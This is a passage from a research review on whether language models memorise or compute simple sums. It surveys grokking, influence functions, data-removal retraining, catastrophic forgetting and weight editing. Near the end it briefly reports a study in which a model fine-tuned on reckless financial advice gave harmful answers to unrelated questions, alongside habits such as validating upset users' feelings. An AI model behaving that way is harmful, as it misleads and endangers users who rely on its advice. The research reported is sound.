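The change in Lee and colleagues' result from 66% to 90% raises the question of how much we can learn from a single run. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, tested this with a transformer small enough to retrain hundreds of times. It had 11,856 weights and had been pretrained on web text, though not enough to write coherently. One of its tasks was to add two single-digit numbers and give only the last digit of the sum, so the right answer to 7 + 5 was 2.

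Ootani trained the network on 80 of the 100 possible pairs and counted a run as successful if it got at least 70% of the other 20 right at its best point. How often this happened depended strongly on weight decay:

| Weight decay | Successful runs | Average best accuracy on held-out sums |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 42% |
| 0.01 | 27% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 82% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 2% |

The same network, trained on the same share of the table, can therefore appear to memorise or to generalise well. The random seed matters too. In a related experiment, Ootani trained addition networks that differed only in their seed. One got 97% of its training pairs and 10% of the other pairs right, while another got 98% of its training pairs and 99% of the others right.

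The way a computer rounds numbers can determine whether a run succeeds. Ootani ran 300 seeds twice, changing only the number of processor threads, which affects the order in which the computer adds long lists of numbers and therefore how it rounds them. The outcome changed for 49 seeds, although the total number of successes was similar, at 74 and 81. With 100 matched seeds, the success rate was 86% on an ordinary processor and 85% on a graphics processor. An early comparison had shown 95% and 45%, but that difference came from the choice of seeds.

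Ootani also tested what share of the problems must be in training before the network starts to succeed, using harder tasks with four inputs and 10,000 possible problems. The network had to calculate *a* × *b* + *c* × *d*, divide by a fixed number and give the remainder. When it divided by 7, it failed in all three runs with 5% of the problems in training and succeeded in all three with 10%. When it divided by 10, it succeeded in 4 of 10 runs with 20% and in all 10 with 30%. Tasks with more possible answers generally needed a larger share of the problems in training. A separate task with three inputs showed the same tendency, with exceptions near the threshold.

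These thresholds are below the critical coverage of about 40% in the parallelogram theory, while 80% was often not enough for simple addition. A percentage is therefore hard to interpret without the size of the table. For the single-digit task, 80% is 80 examples, while for the larger tasks 20% is 2,000. In a related effect of table size, Nanda and colleagues' networks grokked on a clock with 113 places but generalised without delay on one with 401.

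Splitting a problem into parts can turn low coverage into high coverage. Ootani trained one network on 160 examples of the four-input task, or 1.6% of the possible problems, and it failed in every run. Ootani then split the same number of examples between two networks, one for single-digit multiplication and one for addition, so each was trained on 80 examples, or 80% of its possible problems. Combined, the two networks succeeded in all 10 runs with weight decay of 0.1. Adding column by column has the same advantage, which is why 1% of the three-digit sums was enough for Lee and colleagues' networks.

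### Why removing 5 + 7 was fatal in one experiment

Barron and White removed far less than any of these researchers, but their three larger networks still got 5 + 7 wrong every time. The table compares the main experiments.

| Removed from training | Examples left | Where the network could still learn the missing part | Result on removed problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 + 7, 7 + 5, 5 − 7 and 7 − 5 | 196 | Only from problems with one of the two digits | All wrong in the three larger networks |
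| A random 30% of two-digit sums | About 7,000 | From neighbouring sums and the same digits in other sums | All right |
| A block of 441 two-digit sums | About 9,560 | From more distant sums and other columns | Wrong in the middle of the block |
| 500 of the three-digit numbers | 10,000 | From the same digits in every column | All right in reverse order |
| The digit 5 in one column | 10,000 | From the other two columns | 90% to 95% right in reverse order |
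| The digit 0 as a number | 10,000 | Only from answers such as 10 | Models failed |
| 20 of 100 sums, last digit only | 80 | From other sums with the same digits | Depended on weight decay and seed |

Network size is unlikely to explain the conflict. Barron and White argue that their larger networks memorised because they had room to, but their largest network had the same design as Lee and colleagues' NanoGPT, with six layers and about 10.6 million weights. At Morris and colleagues' rate, a network of that size could hold 38 million bits, far more than the roughly 110,000 bits in Lee and colleagues' 10,000 training answers. NanoGPT still learned to add numbers it had never seen.

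Distance from the nearest training example doesn't explain the failure either. Barron and White left all the neighbours of 5 + 7 in the training data, including 5 + 6, 4 + 7 and 6 + 7. GPT-2 coped with a missing block of 121 sums, even though those in the middle were much further from any training example than 5 + 7 was.

A better explanation is that their networks were trained only on single-digit sums, which gave them no other examples of adding 5 and 7. In Lee and colleagues' data, a 5 and a 7 can appear together in any of three columns and in thousands of sums. Training on longer sums also encourages a network to learn the column steps, because each step helps with many answers. In a single-digit table, each step is used for only one sum and its reversed pair, so learning it separately from the answer brings much less benefit.

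Barron and White's networks also went through their 196 problems about 15,000 times, whereas Hu and colleagues' GPT-2 went through its training data 100 times and the models that never saw zero went through theirs about 320 times. The extra repetition may have favoured memorisation, but long training can also lead to grokking, so its effect is hard to predict.

Bad luck with the seed could explain some of the failures but probably not all. Ootani's network is the closest comparison, since it also learned from a table of 100 digit pairs and its size was between those of Barron and White's two middle networks. Without weight decay, it got 42% of its held-out sums right on average. If Barron and White's two middle networks had the same chance of getting 5 + 7 right, they would both fail together about a third of the time. With weight decay of 0.1, Ootani's average was 82%. At that rate, all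 three larger networks would fail together less than 1% of the time, but all three did fail when Barron and White retrained them with that weight decay.

This calculation is rough because the two experiments differed. Ootani's network gave a single digit as its answer, had some pretraining and learned only addition. Barron and White's networks had to write both digits of 12, started from scratch and learned subtraction at the same time. Their learning rates ranged from about three times Ootani's for the two middle networks to 300 times lower than Ootani's for the largest. Any of these differences could matter, and nobody appears to have tested them separately.

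## Whether large language models need to have seen a particular sum

Unlike Barron and White's networks, a large language model is also trained on long sums, prices, timetables and computer code, so it has many more chances to learn the properties of 5 and 7. The direct test would be to remove 5 + 7 = 12 from its pretraining text and retrain it, but nobody appears to have published such a test. The evidence is therefore indirect, and much of it concerns facts or behaviours unrelated to addition.

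### Why the direct test is so hard

A common sum appears in many forms. A web page may give it as "5+7=12", as a row in a table, or as a market that opens at five in the morning and closes seven hours later at noon. A narrow filter misses most of these, but widening it removes far too much other text. Nadkarni and colleagues mention an earlier experiment on factual questions, in which deleting every document that contained all of a question's key terms removed 30% of the pretraining data. That filter covered many questions at once, but a filter for a single sum could also remove a lot, because 5, 7 and 12 are much more common than most names, and most pages that contain all three have nothing to do with adding them.

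The strictest filter in Liu and colleagues' experiments on ordinary text deleted anything that shared five tokens in a row with a target passage. This would not reliably remove a sum, because "5 + 7 = 12" is only about five tokens long, and the filter could delete that version but miss "5+7=12".

The cost of training a model twice is another obstacle. In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) measured the effect of a single training example by training 32 small GPT-2 models, with 124 million weights each, from scratch on 2.5 billion tokens of web text. At step 200 of 9,536, they inserted a 194-token passage once. Fifty steps later, models that had seen the passage gave its tokens about 4% more probability, on average, than models that had seen a different passage in the same place. By the end of training, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect a difference.

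A single early mention of 5 + 7 = 12 would probably fade in the same way, so a removal test has to take out nearly all the mentions to have any chance of an effect. The experiment doesn't show that a model forgets a sum that appears thousands of times in its training data, and a passage inserted near the end of training would have had less time to fade.

Two runs may not be enough either, because identical runs can give different results. Nadkarni and colleagues therefore ran each version of their experiments three or five times.

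Bordt and Pawelczyk saved compute by putting ten experiments into one training run. Their main model had 1.5 billion weights and trained on 210 billion tokens, of which the ten experiments changed 1.8%. The experiments hardly affected one another. A researcher could use the same method to hold out several sums at once. But sums do provide evidence about one another, so removing too many would turn the experiment into a test of coverage.

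In one of the ten experiments, Bordt and Pawelczyk replaced 0.09% of the training data with artificial school maths problems. The model became much better at such problems and slightly better at problems that needed more steps than any of the added ones. It could not have copied whole solutions to these longer problems from the added data, but it could have recalled the individual sums inside them.

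Removing sums from a later stage of training takes much less computation. *Integrating Arithmetic Learning Improves Mathematical Reasoning in Smaller Models* (2025) describes a test with GPT-2 and FlanT5-Base, two small, already pretrained models. The researchers trained them on computer-generated arithmetic and then on word problems from GSM8K, a collection of school maths questions. When they removed from the arithmetic the calculations that appeared in the GSM8K test, the results were much the same. The models had evidently learned something more general from the arithmetic than the answers they would need later. But the researchers kept all single-digit calculations because they expected a model to memorise those, so they did not test the effect of removing sums such as 5 + 7. The models could also have seen any of the removed calculations in pretraining. By contrast, the filtered web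 text in *Nothing from Something* had lost nearly all its written arithmetic.

### Frequent numbers and right answers

The best-known evidence that models depend on what they have seen comes from an older generation of models. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Numerical Reasoning*, studied GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights, and two smaller models trained on the same public text. They counted how often each number appeared in that text. They then asked the models questions such as "What is 24 times 18?", usually after a few solved examples, and compared accuracy for common and rare numbers:

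*gap = accuracy for the most frequent 10% − accuracy for the least frequent 10%*

They also calculated the gap using how often the two numbers in a question appeared close together, and how often one of them appeared close to the answer. All the numbers in the questions were below 100. The table gives GPT-J's results, with the gaps in percentage points.

| Task | Solved examples shown | Accuracy | Gap by one number | Gap by both numbers | Gap by one number and the answer |
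|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 2 | 80.6% | 29.2 | 32.1 | 44.5 |
| Addition | 16 | 83.9% | 17.9 | 24.8 | 22.4 |
| Multiplication | 2 | 25.5% | 69.2 | 83.9 | 87.0 |
| Multiplication | 16 | 25.4% | 64.1 | 76.1 | 77.8 |

These differences are large, considering that even the rarer numbers appeared millions of times. Memorisation could explain them if frequent numbers also appear in more written sums, because the model would then have stored more of the answers for those numbers.

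However, a model that computes its answers imperfectly could show the same pattern. Ordinary text is full of small and round numbers, as the review *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) notes, and these are often easier to add. The sum 20 + 10 needs no carrying, while 67 + 58 needs it twice. The larger gap for pairs of numbers could also arise without the model having stored any pairs. The most frequent pairs mostly consist of two frequent numbers, so if the frequency of each number separately affects accuracy, the effect will be larger when both are common or both are rare.

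Frequency could also affect how well a model represents a number. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, found that they could read a number's value from its embedding almost perfectly in a range of models. The remaining imprecision explained a large part of the models' mistakes in elementary arithmetic, and adjusting the embeddings to fit the general pattern more closely reduced those mistakes. A model that saw 24 more often than 23 in training may represent 24 more accurately, which would help with every sum that contains 24, including sums that nobody has ever written down. These findings make this explanation plausible for GPT-J but do not test it.

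Part of the gap may have little to do with arithmetic. The gap for addition fell from 29.2 to 17.9 points when Razeghi and colleagues showed GPT-J 16 examples instead of 2, although its weights, and therefore any stored sums, stayed the same. With no examples, GPT-J got only 1.6% of additions right, and many of its wrong answers must have come from failing to recognise what it was being asked to do.

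Razeghi and colleagues checked for memorisation by excluding questions with frequent combinations of numbers from their analysis. The correlation remained strong, so they concluded that direct memorisation could not be the only explanation. Their result shows that GPT-J did not add all numbers equally well. This counts against a perfect general method, but GPT-J could still have used stored sums or partial rules.

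Nobody seems to have repeated the count on models released in 2025 or 2026. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* still lists number frequency as a cause of arithmetic errors, but relies on evidence from 2023 that frequency predicts accuracy much better than model size does. *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026) treats frequency and the way a model splits numbers into tokens as factors researchers need to control for when they compare numerical answers, but it also cites the earlier studies.

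Newer models make fewer mistakes on two-digit sums, so repeating the study with those sums would leave less room for an accuracy gap between rare and common ones. Llama3.1-8B got 98% of such sums right in Kantamneni and Tegmark's test. Even if all its mistakes had been on the least frequent 10% of sums, the gap would have been at most 20 percentage points. A useful repeat would need harder calculations, which are also less likely to appear word for word in the training data.

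### Tracing an answer back to documents

Counting numbers says nothing about which documents a model learned from. Influence functions address that more directly, by estimating how an answer would change if one training document counted for slightly more or less. The estimate needs only the finished model:

*influence of document x = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)*

Here *θ* is the model's weights, *f* is the log-probability of the answer, and *L* is the loss on document *x*, which is high when the model predicts the document badly. The gradients *∇f* and *∇L* describe how *f* and *L* change with each weight. The Hessian matrix *H* measures how sharply the loss on all the training data rises when the weights move away from their trained values. Because *f* is the log-probability of the answer, a positive score means that the document makes the answer more likely.

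Suppose a network has a single weight, and raising it increases the answer's log-probability at a rate of 3 per unit and lowers the document's loss at a rate of 2 per unit. If *H* is 4, the influence is −3 × ¼ × (−2) = 1.5. If the rest of the training data held the weight in place ten times more firmly, *H* would be 40 and the influence would be 0.15.

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) applied this method to two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. Scoring all the pretraining data for one question would have taken about as much computing as pretraining, so they sampled 5 million documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, and scored each document for 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions per model.

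The factual questions were about things such as the height of the tallest mountain. Half of the reasoning questions involved finding the slope of a line between two points. The rest were two-step arithmetic problems, such as (7 − 4) × 7, for the smaller model and simple equations for the larger one. Ruis and colleagues then looked for the answer to each question in its 500 most influential documents, the top 0.01%.

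| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 0.01% | Reasoning questions with the answer in the top 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 55% | 2 of 40 |
| 35 billion weights | 30% | None |

For the two reasoning questions, the answers to the separate steps were in different documents. The answers to many other steps were in the sample but did not rank highly. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, a search of part of the sample found the answer to at least one step in documents outside the top 500.

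A document that influenced a model's answer to one reasoning question also tended to influence its answers to other questions of the same type with different numbers. This was mostly not the case for the factual questions. For the slope questions, the most influential documents often contained a formula or computer code for calculating a slope. Ruis and colleagues concluded that the models were applying procedures learned from many documents rather than retrieving answers.

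### How far the influence scores support that conclusion

The models wrote out their arithmetic in steps, and the scores cover the whole written answer. For (7 − 4) × 7, the smaller model wrote that it would start with the brackets, worked out 7 − 4 = 3, and then multiplied 3 by 7 to get 21. Documents that set out calculations in a similar way could score highly even if the model recalled 3 × 7 = 21 from memory. Ruis and colleagues found that the format of the steps explained some of the correlation between questions, although they attribute most of it to the procedure. The result is good evidence that the model had learned how to organise a two-step calculation, but much weaker evidence about how it gets the answer to each step, which is the part that resembles 5 + 7.

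A sum as common as 3 × 7 = 21 also poses a problem for the formula. When a model already predicts a piece of text almost perfectly, that text contributes almost nothing to the gradient *∇L*. A document that states the sum would therefore get a low score for it, even if the model had learned the answer from thousands of such documents. Copies cause the same problem for counterfactual memorisation. Before searching for answers, Ruis and colleagues divided each score by the size of the document's gradient, which corrects for documents with small gradients overall. But a short sum makes up only a few of a document's 512 tokens, so this may not correct for the sum's own small contribution.

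Some factual results also show why a missing answer is hard to interpret. For 70% of the larger model's factual questions, the answer was also missing from the top 500 documents, even though the model could only answer those questions from memory. The factual questions were chosen so that the model got half of them wrong, and many concerned obscure facts that the sample may not have contained. The contrast with the reasoning questions is still striking, because Ruis and colleagues knew that the sample contained many of the arithmetic steps.

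Ruis and colleagues also discuss the possibility that their sample missed the documents that mattered, and that the models could be relying on rare documents containing the right calculations. They think this unlikely, partly because the documents that did rank highly were clearly relevant. The objection is especially weak for sums of small numbers, because such sums are very common.

A more serious limitation is that influence scores are estimates. Ruis and colleagues calculated them only for the weights in the MLPs, treated the layers as independent and ignored the data from fine-tuning, the training that followed pretraining. They tested the method by removing influential documents from a model's fine-tuning data and retraining it, which reduced accuracy more than removing random documents. However, Speck and Shepard cite earlier work showing that influence functions do not match the effect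 of removing one example and retraining.

Researchers can check the estimates more thoroughly on small models, because a model with 35 billion weights is too expensive to retrain 100 times. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) compares the losses that the influence scores predict with the actual losses of 100 retrained versions of GPT-2, each trained on half of a small collection of Wikipedia text.

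### Changing the text and training again

Retraining avoids these approximations, and Nadkarni and colleagues reduced the computation needed by repeating only a short stretch of pretraining. They used OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights and chose facts that the models had first learned during that stretch. They replaced the documents that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France, which changed at most 4.7% of the data. Accuracy on those facts fell, but it stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above the score from always guessing the most common answer.

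To remove that remaining advantage, they had to replace every document that mentioned either half of a fact, which meant changing between 17% and 44% of the data. Like Oji and colleagues' stricter method, this removes much more than one fact.

The gentler version could work for sums. A researcher could find the stretch of training in which a model first gets a particular sum right, remove the statements of that sum, and run the stretch again. But the model would keep what it had learned from earlier copies of the sum.

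Adding an unfamiliar kind of sum to the training data avoids that problem. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo models from scratch on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text mixed with modular addition in a made-up notation. They picked 100 random tokens from the model's vocabulary and secretly assigned each one a number from 0 to 99, so nothing on the web could reveal the answers. For example, if "zebrafish" stood for 5 and "resort" for 7, "zebrafish resort" would be followed by the word for 12.

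There were 10,000 such sums, and Huang and colleagues held out half of them. They varied how often the other half appeared, from roughly 1,000 examples in every batch of training text to one example in every ten batches. Over a full run of 50,000 batches, each training sum would appear about 10,000 times at the highest frequency and about once at the lowest. They also varied the model's size from 4 million to 4 billion weights.

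Only larger models learned to answer the held-out sums, and only when the training sums appeared often in their data. Half of all the sums were in training, so about half of the held-out ones also appeared there with their two numbers swapped, which could have helped. But the models that succeeded had also developed the circular patterns found in small networks that add by rotation, and models with more of these patterns did better on held-out sums.

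Frequent practice made the models better at sums they had never seen, so the older correlation with number frequency could come from learning a rule as well as from storing answers. The larger models were the ones that generalised here, which complicates Barron and White's claim that spare capacity encourages memorisation.

Huang and colleagues attribute the advantage of larger models to reduced interference. In a small model, learning from ordinary text overwrites what the model has just learned from a rare task before the next example arrives. A larger model retains more of what it learned and can build on it. They tested this with a second made-up task, in which the model had to say which of two words stood for the larger number. Models did worse when the examples came in bursts separated by long gaps than when the same number came steadily. Retaining individual examples may therefore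 be a step towards learning the rule.

The setting is harsher than ordinary arithmetic in one respect, because a made-up word for 5 appears only in the task and elsewhere with its usual meaning, while the digit 5 also appears in prices, dates and many other kinds of number. Huang and colleagues did not try to reproduce that variety. They note that the frequency of a natural task is hard to measure because the task occurs in so many forms, and they could only estimate a minimum frequency for ordinary sums below 100.

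A model can also lose a rule after learning it. In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) trained a model with 11.5 million weights on web text and tested whether it continued "Sue cried because" with "she". By step 925 it chose the right pronoun on 94% of test items. By step 3,500 it almost never did, because a general preference for "he" had become stronger. The researchers had removed nothing from the training data. When trained on a collection of simple stories, where evidence for the rule was much more frequent, the model kept the rule in every run. In publicly available models trained by other groups, the same rule faded in the smaller ones but not in those with 410 million weights or more.

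Li and Sreedhar then changed the evidence for a different rule, the use of "an" before a vowel. Accuracy fell from 96% to 67% when they made half of the correct examples wrong, and to zero when they made all of them wrong. Adding wrong examples is a much stronger intervention than removing correct ones. Li and Sreedhar point to earlier experiments in which models learned a grammatical construction even after researchers removed the direct evidence for it. If addition works similarly, removing 5 + 7 should matter little as long as other sums still support the rule. But a model tested only at the end of training could fail on a held-out sum that it could do earlier.

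### When removing the blamed documents changes nothing

With influence scores, researchers can run a removal test that takes less work, deleting only the highest-scoring documents and training again. In 2026, researchers tried this on the fine-tuning of OLMo 3, a newer 7-billion-weight model in the same family. They looked at habits that seemed to appear during fine-tuning, such as presenting both sides of an issue or telling upset users that their feelings are valid. They scored about 25,000 training examples with several methods, including the kind of influence function that Ruis and colleagues used, and removed the top 10% or 25%.

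For most of the habits, this worked no better than removing the same number of examples at random. The main exception was refusing requests, which became less common. Most of the habits also appeared in models fine-tuned only on coding problems or only on reasoning problems. The researchers' best guess is that the model had already learned these habits in earlier training, and that almost any fine-tuning as an assistant brought them out.

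They also tried the methods on a case where they knew the cause. A model trained on a mix of 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice and 6,000 harmless conversations gave harmful answers to unrelated questions 18.7% of the time. Removing the 6,000 examples with the highest influence scores reduced this to 12.2%, hardly better than the 13.9% from random removal. When another language model read and scored the examples instead, removing its top 6,000 reduced the rate to zero. Poor scoring therefore doesn't fully explain the failure with the habits, but influence functions did not do well even in this easier case.

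A removal test is easier to set up for a sum than for a habit such as validating feelings, which has no exact definition and might be encouraged slightly by text on almost any subject. A sum has one right answer, and a researcher can list many of the ways to write it. But the result is harder to interpret for a sum, because a model can work out the missing answer from other sums, whereas it can't calculate a habit from anything. If a model still answered 12 after the documents that scored highest for 5 + 7 were removed, it could be adding or reproducing a memorised answer from one of the many copies that the scores had missed.

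## Whether deleting a sum after training is like never having learned it

A researcher who cannot afford to retrain a large model without 5 + 7 can try to remove the sum from the finished model, either by training it on something else until it gets the sum wrong or by changing its weights directly. The model may then fail as a model that never saw the sum would, but still keep traces of the sum. Researchers have studied this problem since the 1980s, and one of the earliest experiments used addition.

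### Sums that wiped out other sums

In 1989, McCloskey and Cohen trained a small neural network on the 17 "ones" sums (1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and 1 + 2 to 1 + 9). Once the network knew these thoroughly, they trained it on the "twos", such as 2 + 5. Within 15 trials the network had lost the ones, according to French's review, *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (1999). People forget much more slowly. In an older experiment French cites for comparison, people learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. Their memory of the old pairs faded gradually.

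Researchers call the sudden loss catastrophic interference. The network uses many of the same weights for the ones and the twos, even though the two sets of sums do not contradict each other. Training on 2 + 5 adjusts those weights, and with no ones left in the data, nothing corrects the damage to 1 + 5.

The network had most likely memorised 17 answers and spread them over shared weights. If it had stored each sum separately, it would not have lost the ones. If it had learned a general method of adding, it would probably have kept them too, because it would have needed little adjustment to get the twos right. The ones could hardly have taught it a general method, though. Apart from reversed pairs, no two of them have the same answer, so on the parallelogram theory they do not constrain where the digits lie.

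The experiment doesn't show whether the ones had gone completely. A network can get every answer wrong even though its weights are closer to correct than a new network's would be.

### Relearning some items brings back others

Hinton and Sejnowski reported evidence of such leftovers in 1986. When they retrained a damaged network on some of the items it used to know, it also got better at the others. Hinton and Plaut (1987), in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, analysed the effect. They taught a network 100 random pairs, in which the question and the answer were each a string of ten 0s and 1s. They then taught it five new pairs, which disturbed the old ones, and retrained it on 50 of the original 100. Early in the retraining, the other 50 improved almost as much. The same happened when they retrained the network on only ten pairs and tested the other 90.

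Because the pairs were random, the network could not have inferred the missing answers from the ones it was retrained on. The improvement had to come from what remained of the original training. Hinton and Plaut attributed it to distributed storage. If each pair depends on many connections, and each connection serves many pairs, then retraining on a few pairs pushes all the weights back towards their old values. If each pair were stored separately, retraining on some would not restore the others.

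Retraining a damaged network on one item can also restore another, as an example with two weights shows. Suppose the weights are 3 and 4, and the output is the total of the weights whose inputs are switched on. Item A switches on both inputs and gives 7, and item B switches on only the first and gives 3. If damage adds 1 to each weight, A gives 9 and B gives 4. Retraining on A alone lowers both weights equally until A gives 7 again. The weights are then back at 3 and 4, so B gives 3 again.

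With other damage, retraining on A can make B worse. If the damage changes the weights to 4 and 1, A gives 5, and retraining on A raises them to 5 and 2. B now gives 5, which is further from 3 than before. But after damage in a random direction, retraining on A is more likely to help B than harm it, so on average it improves B.

Hinton and Plaut measured this transfer as the improvement in B from retraining on A, divided by the improvement from retraining on B itself. For small steps of a fixed size, the ratio is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, the directions in which training would move the weights for A and for B. For a network with one output, no hidden layer and inputs of 0 or 1, they showed that its expected value is:

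*average transfer = n_AB² / (n_A × n_B)*

Here *n_A* and *n_B* are the numbers of inputs that A and B switch on, and *n_AB* is the number they share. In the example above, this gives 1² / (2 × 1) = 0.5. For random strings in which half the inputs are on, it gives 0.25. The effect of retraining a single item is modest, but the effects of several items add up. If 50 of 100 items are retrained, the others should at first improve 94% as fast as the retrained ones. If ten are retrained, the same formula gives 77%. The effect shrinks as retraining goes on, and it disappears for items whose gradients are at right angles.

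In *Free-Lunch Learning*, Stone and Jupp later proved that distributed storage necessarily leads to this kind of recovery in neural network models. We can safely infer distributed storage from recovery only if nothing else could have brought the items back. *Recovery of unrehearsed items in connectionist models* (1998) distinguishes recovery, which depends on the original learning, from generalisation, which does not. Both are possible for sums, but only recovery is possible for random pairs.

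Suppose McCloskey and Cohen had retrained their network on half of the ones facts, and it had then answered the other half correctly again. The network might have kept traces of the other half, or it might have learned during retraining that adding 1 gives the next number. They could have tested this by giving the same training to a second network that had never learned the ones facts. If the second network did equally well on the other half, the first network's success would not be evidence of memory.

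### Cutting out weights that few texts use

Nikankin and colleagues switched off neurons that they had already matched to arithmetic patterns. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) edited a model to stop it from reciting passages of its training data. They found that the edit also damaged the model's arithmetic, which they had not been looking for.

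Their method relies on curvature, which the Hessian matrix in influence functions also measures. A direction in the weights is sharply curved if a small move along it makes the model's predictions much worse, and flat if the move makes almost no difference.

For a single memorised passage, some directions in the weights are very sharp, meaning they have high curvature, and a small change along them stops the model from reciting the passage correctly. But different passages depend on different directions. Over 1,000 documents, a direction with a curvature of 1 for every document has an average curvature of 1, while a direction that matters only for one memorised passage, with a curvature of 100, has an average of 0.1. The second direction looks flat in the average even though it is essential for that passage. Merullo and colleagues therefore expected the directions that are flattest on average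 to include those that the model uses for recitation.

A model with 7 billion weights has far too many directions to measure one at a time, so they used an approximation called K-FAC. For each weight matrix, K-FAC needs only two sets of statistics, which the researchers collected from about 20 million tokens of text. One records which inputs to the matrix tend to occur together, and the other does the same for the gradients at its output. Each set breaks down into separate patterns of different strengths. Pairing an output pattern *i* with an input pattern *j* gives one component of the weight matrix, and its curvature is approximately the product of the two strengths:

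*curvature of component (i, j) ≈ λi × μj*

The components add up to the original matrix, so a researcher can remove some and keep the rest.

Merullo and colleagues applied this to OLMo-2 7B. They kept the most curved components until these accounted for 60% of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero. The discarded components were the flattest, so they must have made up more than 40% of the components by number. The researchers changed only two of the three weight matrices in the MLPs of layers 23, 24 and 25, out of 32 layers. They chose these settings by trying several and checking how well each suppressed passages the model was known to recite.

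| Task | Before the cut | After the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Reciting passages from the training data | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| Completing historical quotations | 99.9% | 16.1% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% |
| School maths word problems (GSM8K) | 67.5% | 44.7% |
| Harder exam questions in mathematics | 23.4% | 15.8% |
| Trivia questions from memory | 78.0% | 64.8% |
| Trivia questions with a source text supplied | 76.0% | 72.0% |
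| Science questions with the relevant fact supplied | 88.8% | 89.4% |
| Evaluating true-or-false expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% |
| Logical deduction with three objects | 56.4% | 60.8% |
| Logical deduction with seven objects | 32.8% | 30.4% |

Recitation nearly disappeared, while logical reasoning stayed about the same or improved slightly. Recall of facts declined and arithmetic declined more, though neither fell as far as recitation. The model also became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text.

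One of the word problems, which asks for the total number of sheep in three cities, shows how narrow the damage could be. The edited model wrote the same steps as the original and correctly worked out 4 × 20 = 80 and 2 × 80 = 160. It then added 20 + 80 + 160 and got 220, while the original model got the correct total of 260.

### Why this does not show that arithmetic is memorised

Merullo and colleagues suggest that arithmetic relies on specialised directions in the weights, "regardless of whether those individual datapoints are memorized". They do not claim that the table shows the model had memorised its arithmetic. The model may have memorised particular problems, or it may need rarely used directions to calculate exactly. Merullo and colleagues also accept that flat directions could hold a precise structure such as the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark described.

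The method cannot show which of the three views of addition explains the drop, because average curvature reflects how much of the sampled text depends on a direction. A circuit that could add any two numbers, even pairs it had never seen, would look flat if only a small part of the text involved addition. A lookup for numbers ending in 6 and 9 would look flatter, and a stored answer to one sum would look flattest.

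Another result in the same paper suggests that arithmetic and recitation do not depend on exactly the same weights. The researchers compared their cut with BalancedSubnet, a method that learns which weights to switch off from a list of memorised passages. BalancedSubnet reduced recitation of other passages from the same collection to 6.0%, but the model still got 27.2% of the multi-step arithmetic and 61.0% of the school maths problems right. The model therefore lost most of this recitation and kept most of its arithmetic. However, it could still complete 60% of the historical quotations, so BalancedSubnet removed a narrower range of memorised text than the researchers' cut did.

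Merullo and colleagues also tried their method on an image classifier trained with random labels on 10% of its images. The classifier could learn those labels only by memorising them. The cut reduced the share of these images given their memorised label from 81.6% to 3.5%, and raised the share given their true label from 10.5% to 66.5%. The classifier had evidently been able to recognise many of these images before the cut, but had given the memorised labels instead.

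The equivalent for addition would be a model that has memorised 5 + 7 = 12 and can also compute it. If a cut removed only the memorised answer, the model would still answer 12 by computing it. OLMo's arithmetic got worse, which means that the cut also damaged whatever computation the model had, or that the model had no way to compute many of the answers.

Testing held-out sums could help decide between these explanations. A researcher could train a model without certain sums, check that it still gets them right, and then make the cut. The model has no stored answers to those sums, so if it loses them as often as the sums it trained on, the cut must have damaged a computation.

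The cut may also affect single-digit sums differently from the problems in these tests. Merullo and colleagues found that accuracy on the most common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, changed by a few percentage points. On the rarest kind, the chief executives of companies, it fell by 78% of its original value. (They ranked the facts using results from an earlier OLMo model, so the order is approximate.) If sums follow the same pattern, the cut should damage 5 + 7 less than 67 + 58.

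### How far an edited fact spreads

The curvature cut affects thousands of abilities at once, whereas knowledge editing aims to change the answer to a single question. Editing looks like the most direct way to remove 5 + 7 = 12, but a proper edit should also change what follows from the fact. For example, if a footballer moves to a different club, the league he plays in may change too.

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested three editing methods on models ranging from GPT-2 to a 20-billion-weight model. They counted only edits that had worked, and only related questions that the model could answer beforehand. After an edit, GPT-2 correctly answered between 14% and 39% of questions about the edit's consequences, depending on the method and the kind of consequence. But edits carried over to other names for the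 same person with at least 86.8% accuracy in every setting, so changing a fact about the musician Prince would usually also change it for "Prince Roger Nelson".

Well-known subjects were harder to edit consistently. With one method on GPT-J, accuracy on logical consequences was 53.8% for randomly chosen facts and 5.5% for facts about popular subjects. A sum as common as 5 + 7 might be more like the popular subjects, since it is connected to many other facts. Larger models handled consequences better. But putting the new fact in the prompt and asking the model to imagine it was true worked better than changing the weights, in the models on which Cohen and colleagues compared the two.

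The problem persisted in the generation after these early models. In *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked for the cause in both GPT-2 and Llama 2. They measured the cosine of the angle between the gradient for the edited fact and the gradient for a related fact, which is essentially the measure Hinton and Plaut had used for relearning. Edits tended to spread better when the cosine was higher, with a correlation of up to 0.85.

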